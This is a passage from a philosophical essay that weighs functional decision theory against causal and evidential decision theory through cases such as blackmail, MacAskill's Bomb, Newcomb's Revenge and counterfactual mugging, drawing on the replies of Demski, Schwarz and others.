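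But FDT then needs a boundary between modelling a person and knowing a statistic about her, and MacAskill objects that a tiny change in the predictor could move a case across that boundary. Demski replies that CDT has thresholds too, since a small change in the probability of a causal link can also reverse its recommendation. This is a good reply if dependence on a procedure comes in degrees, or if the chooser can be more or less confident that the dependence exists. Her reasons for taking one box then weaken gradually, and the two options are about equally good at the point where she switches.

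### A bomb in plain view

FDT's other change is to ignore what one has seen, and this leads to its most startling advice. Schwarz describes someone being blackmailed over a secret that would ruin her. The blackmailer, who will keep quiet for a single payment of $1, is extremely good at predicting who will pay and seldom approaches anyone who won't. Under FDT she should refuse, because people who would refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz calls such advice insane, because she is already being blackmailed and refusing can't change that.

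In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the blackmailer wants $1,000 and exposure would cost $1,000,000. If there is a probability e that the blackmailer mistakenly approaches someone who would refuse, a policy of refusing costs $1,000,000e on average. A follower of FDT therefore refuses whenever e is below 0.1%, even after she has received the demand and knows that the blackmailer has made a mistake.

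MacAskill's Bomb case is more extreme. The last person in the universe must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs $100. Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated her, and put a bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion predictions. According to a note, the predictor forecast that she would take Right.

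If burning is as bad for her as losing B dollars, the average costs of the two plans are

Take Left: B ÷ 10²⁴

Take Right: $100

If B, the dollar value she places on not burning, is at most 10²⁶, Left is the better plan, and under FDT she should take it despite the bomb. MacAskill argues that any plausible theory must satisfy a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires a person who knows for certain what each act will bring her to choose the act that brings her most. FDT violates this principle here, as updateless choice does in counterfactual mugging.

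Demski replies in the discussion below the essay that someone who would take Left is overwhelmingly likely to find no bomb there. On this view, complaining about the bomb is like complaining about a sensible bet because it happened to lose. But unlike a gambler who has already lost, the person facing the bomb can still save her life for $100. People don't usually think an earlier gamble's being sensible is a reason to make its bad outcome worse.

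*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends the theory by arguing that if the agent's choice and the prediction both depend on her decision procedure, taking one box in Newcomb's problem must be right. MacAskill could accept that dependence in Bomb and still deny that it should guide the agent now that she can see inside the box.

Another reader of MacAskill's essay noticed that the story leaves out what the simulated chooser saw. If she saw an empty Left box, the forecast shows only what the real chooser would do when Left is empty. The best plan is then to take Left when it is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb, so even an updateless chooser who sees a bomb pays the $100 for Right. FDT recommends taking the bomb only if the simulated chooser saw a bomb too.

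In that case, the reader added, she can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she cares only about what happens to herself, she should take Right, because taking Left would kill her if she is real and gain her nothing if she is the simulation. Updateless choice can't accommodate this selfishness, since it ranks whole histories of the world without identifying which person in them is her. A second reader pointed out that even a selfish person would have bound herself to Left before opening her eyes. That is true, but she didn't bind herself, and the first reader didn't see how to show that her selfishness is a mistake. The case therefore remains a strong objection to FDT as advice for a person who can see the bomb.

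### Predictors who reward two-boxers

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory can do best everywhere, since somebody might give a million dollars to followers of EDT and nothing to anyone else. They claim that FDT matches or beats its rivals in "fair" problems, where the chooser's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor doesn't care why someone takes one box. They concede that they can't yet define fairness precisely. For example, a game might punish anyone who acts like a copy of a particular follower of FDT. The outcome depends only on behaviour, but that follower is bound to lose.

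In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The boxes look the same as in Newcomb's original problem, but a demon has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the chooser is someone who would take both boxes in the original. Everyone should take both boxes here, but people who would take one box in the original problem get only $1,000, while those who would take both get $1,001,000.

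Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes this case, because the payoff depends on what the chooser would do in some other problem. Schwarz sees no reason to think it any less fair than the original, in which a predictor also rewards people for a disposition. Suppose someone will face exactly one of the two problems, the forecasts are perfect, and the probability that it is the Revenge is p. Being disposed to take one box in the original problem is then worth

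$1,000,000(1 − p) + $1,000p

and being disposed to take both is worth

$1,000(1 − p) + $1,001,000p

One-boxing is better only if p is below about 49.97%. A reader answered that people constantly reward trustworthiness, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that real people care about integrity, reputation and one another, so everyday cooperation may not resemble Newcomb's problem once we describe what they want. The reader's point is a good practical reason to be trustworthy, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on which predictors exist. An updateless chooser can accept this. She would take both boxes in the original problem if she had initially thought the Revenge more likely, just as she would refuse Nesov's predictor if she had initially thought No-mega likely enough.

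In Schwarz's Procreation case, which needs no demon, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he values existing even if he is miserable. He thinks his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so under FDT he should have them. One reader objected that the father must have reasoned the same way about his own father, and so on without end, so a family that always followed FDT could never have started. This shows only that some ancestor did not reason this way, and Schwarz's case requires just a significant chance that the father followed FDT.

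The case shows what is odd about supposing that FDT itself gives a different answer. The son does best if his father follows FDT and he himself follows CDT, because he then exists thanks to his father's choice and also avoids the misery.

### Success and self-recommendation

The philosopher Preston Greene has proposed judging decision theories primarily by how successful they make the people who follow them. In a 2018 paper on "success-first" decision theories, Greene agreed that evidential choosers' getting rich in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't carry over to other cases. A better theory would make people rich in Newcomb's problem and successful in other cases too. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to much the same standard when they say that anyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT.

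MacAskill answers that this depends on the daughter's world. If people there burned followers of FDT at the stake, her parents would want her to follow something else. In our world, he says, she would do best with rough rules of thumb, since the calculations that any of these theories requires could take years. Schwarz adds that an engineer who wanted successful agents could give them CDT and change their desires. A vengeful agent with CDT would refuse to pay a blackmailer, and one who cared about her twin would cooperate with her. Neither change would make an agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such problems practically never arise.

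Whether followers of FDT or CDT do better also depends on whom we compare. Those who follow FDT do better among all the people a blackmailer might approach, but those who follow CDT do better among people who have already received a demand. A success-first theorist who counts everybody has already assumed much of what Schwarz denies, that outcomes an agent has escaped or missed should still affect her choice.

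Judging a theory by its own standards seems more neutral. In 1982 Skyrms discussed whether decision rules recommend themselves, and Meacham used the idea against CDT's treatment of Eve. Yudkowsky and Soares think the correct theory should endorse its own use. An agent who follows CDT and could rewrite her decision rule would stop using CDT for predictions not yet made, but keep it for those already made. As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, FDT never recommends abandoning it in a fair problem. Richard Pettigrew and colleagues have used a similar test against rules that give extra weight to bad outcomes, showing that such a rule can undermine itself when used to choose among decision rules.

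Failing this test suggests a problem, because a rule that ranks another above itself gives a person a reason to switch if she can. But passing it proves little. Yudkowsky and Soares mention "alphabetical decision theory", which tells people to pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Someone who used it to choose between alphabetical, causal, evidential and functional decision theory would choose the alphabetical one. The test also compares rules that a person might adopt, and she may have no opportunity to adopt one. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the related question of when agents that maximise expected utility keep their properties over time, and sketch results for several versions of updateless choice.

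### Acts, designs and commitments

MacAskill suspects that FDT and CDT aren't rivals. The aim in chess is checkmate, but a player who wants to win should follow advice such as not bringing her queen out too early. In the same way, CDT could be the standard for a right act, while FDT is a proposed procedure for choosing. MacAskill favours "global" CDT, which applies the causal standard to everything separately, so defecting may be the right act in a prisoner's dilemma even though the right sort of person to be is someone who cooperates. Parfit had said something similar about useful dispositions and the acts that result from them.

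Two later writings also move the dispute away from acts. In notes on an essay by Joe Carlsmith, Soares (2022) denies that he can personally control the past, and claims only that a decision procedure controls what lies ahead of each of its instances. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) keeps the same recommendations but proposes that the reason for following them is something like cooperation with one's past self, which is not a matter of decision theory at all. On that reading, the person facing the bomb would take Left because of something like loyalty to her past self, and a time-slice theorist would ask why she owes her past self that loyalty.

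These proposals may explain why hardly any academic decision theorists hold FDT, as *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) reports, while FDT's supporters think its advantages are obvious. But they don't remove the disagreement, because someone holding the blackmailer's letter still has to either pay or refuse, even if we call one the right act and the other the right policy.

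How to evaluate a gamble is a separate question from how choices at different times should fit together. Suppose Nesov's predictor offers only $200 on heads and still asks for $100 on tails. If a person's utility is linear in money and she ranks plans by their expected utility under her prior, paying is worth ½ × $200 − ½ × $100 = $50, so she pays. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows a second person to start from the worst result and add the possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. For her, paying is worth −$100 + ¼ × $300 = −$25, so she refuses. Both people are updateless, and they disagree only about risk. Conversely, two people who evaluate gambles in the same way can disagree about whether an earlier plan should still guide them.

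Brian Weatherson's Single Choice Principle applies to problems where a person has only one real choice. If it is rational for her to plan in advance to act a certain way should the occasion arise, it must be rational for her to act that way when it does. The idea is that "What should I do if the coin lands tails?" and "It has landed tails, so what should I do?" are the same question.

Counterfactual mugging contains only one choice, whether to pay after tails. Between the forecast and the toss, an evidential chooser would plan to pay, but after tails she refuses, so she violates the principle. A follower of FDT would plan to pay and then pay, and a causal chooser would plan to refuse and then refuse, so the principle doesn't favour FDT over CDT here. It would count against CDT if the causal chooser planned before the forecast, but she could answer that planning to pay would then influence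 the forecast. Someone who shares Machina's view of risk could also deny that the questions before the toss and after tails are the same, because the earlier one is about a gamble in which the coin might still land heads. Weatherson accepts that violating the principle doesn't by itself lead to a sure loss.

Demski rejects the idea that acts and policies are separate subjects. *Coherent Care* distinguishes advising someone who has certain beliefs and options from designing a procedure that will choose well, as one might for an AI system. From the design point of view, a decision problem takes in a whole decision procedure and returns what happens and how good it is. The result can depend on what the procedure would do at several choice points, but not on how it works inside. This excludes predictors who punish people simply for following FDT, but it doesn't seem to exclude Newcomb's Revenge,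 where the demon needs to know only what the procedure would do at a different choice point.

On this definition, some familiar problems don't fit some procedures. In one, a lesion causes both cancer and a fondness for smoking, and smoking itself is harmless. Under CDT, a person who enjoys smoking should smoke. But if everyone in her population followed CDT, they would all smoke, so smoking would no longer be evidence of the lesion and the statistics in the story would be wrong for her. Demski thinks it unfair to give a procedure false information and then criticise its answer, so a problem should be "calibrated", meaning that the chooser's probabilities match what really happens. Lewis had resisted a similar restriction because he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational.

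Demski describes two kinds of calibration that favour different theories. The looser requirement is that the chooser's probabilities match how often things happen when she makes a given observation. The transparent-box problem meets this requirement, and since people who leave the $1,000 finish richer on average, Demski concludes that they choose correctly. The stricter requirement is that her beliefs are accurate every time anyone consults her procedure, including when the predictor merely imagines her looking at a million dollars. She must then allow for the possibility that she is imaginary, which gives her an ordinary reason to leave the $1,000, without updateless choice. Demski prefers the looser requirement because it seems to cover more problems, but might come to think that the two cover the same ones.

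So the definition favours updateless choice only if we also accept the looser kind of calibration and judge procedures by their average results. Both are natural for a designer, who doesn't know which box the agent will see. But the person looking at the bomb can see that a trillion trillion of the cases in that average are not hers.
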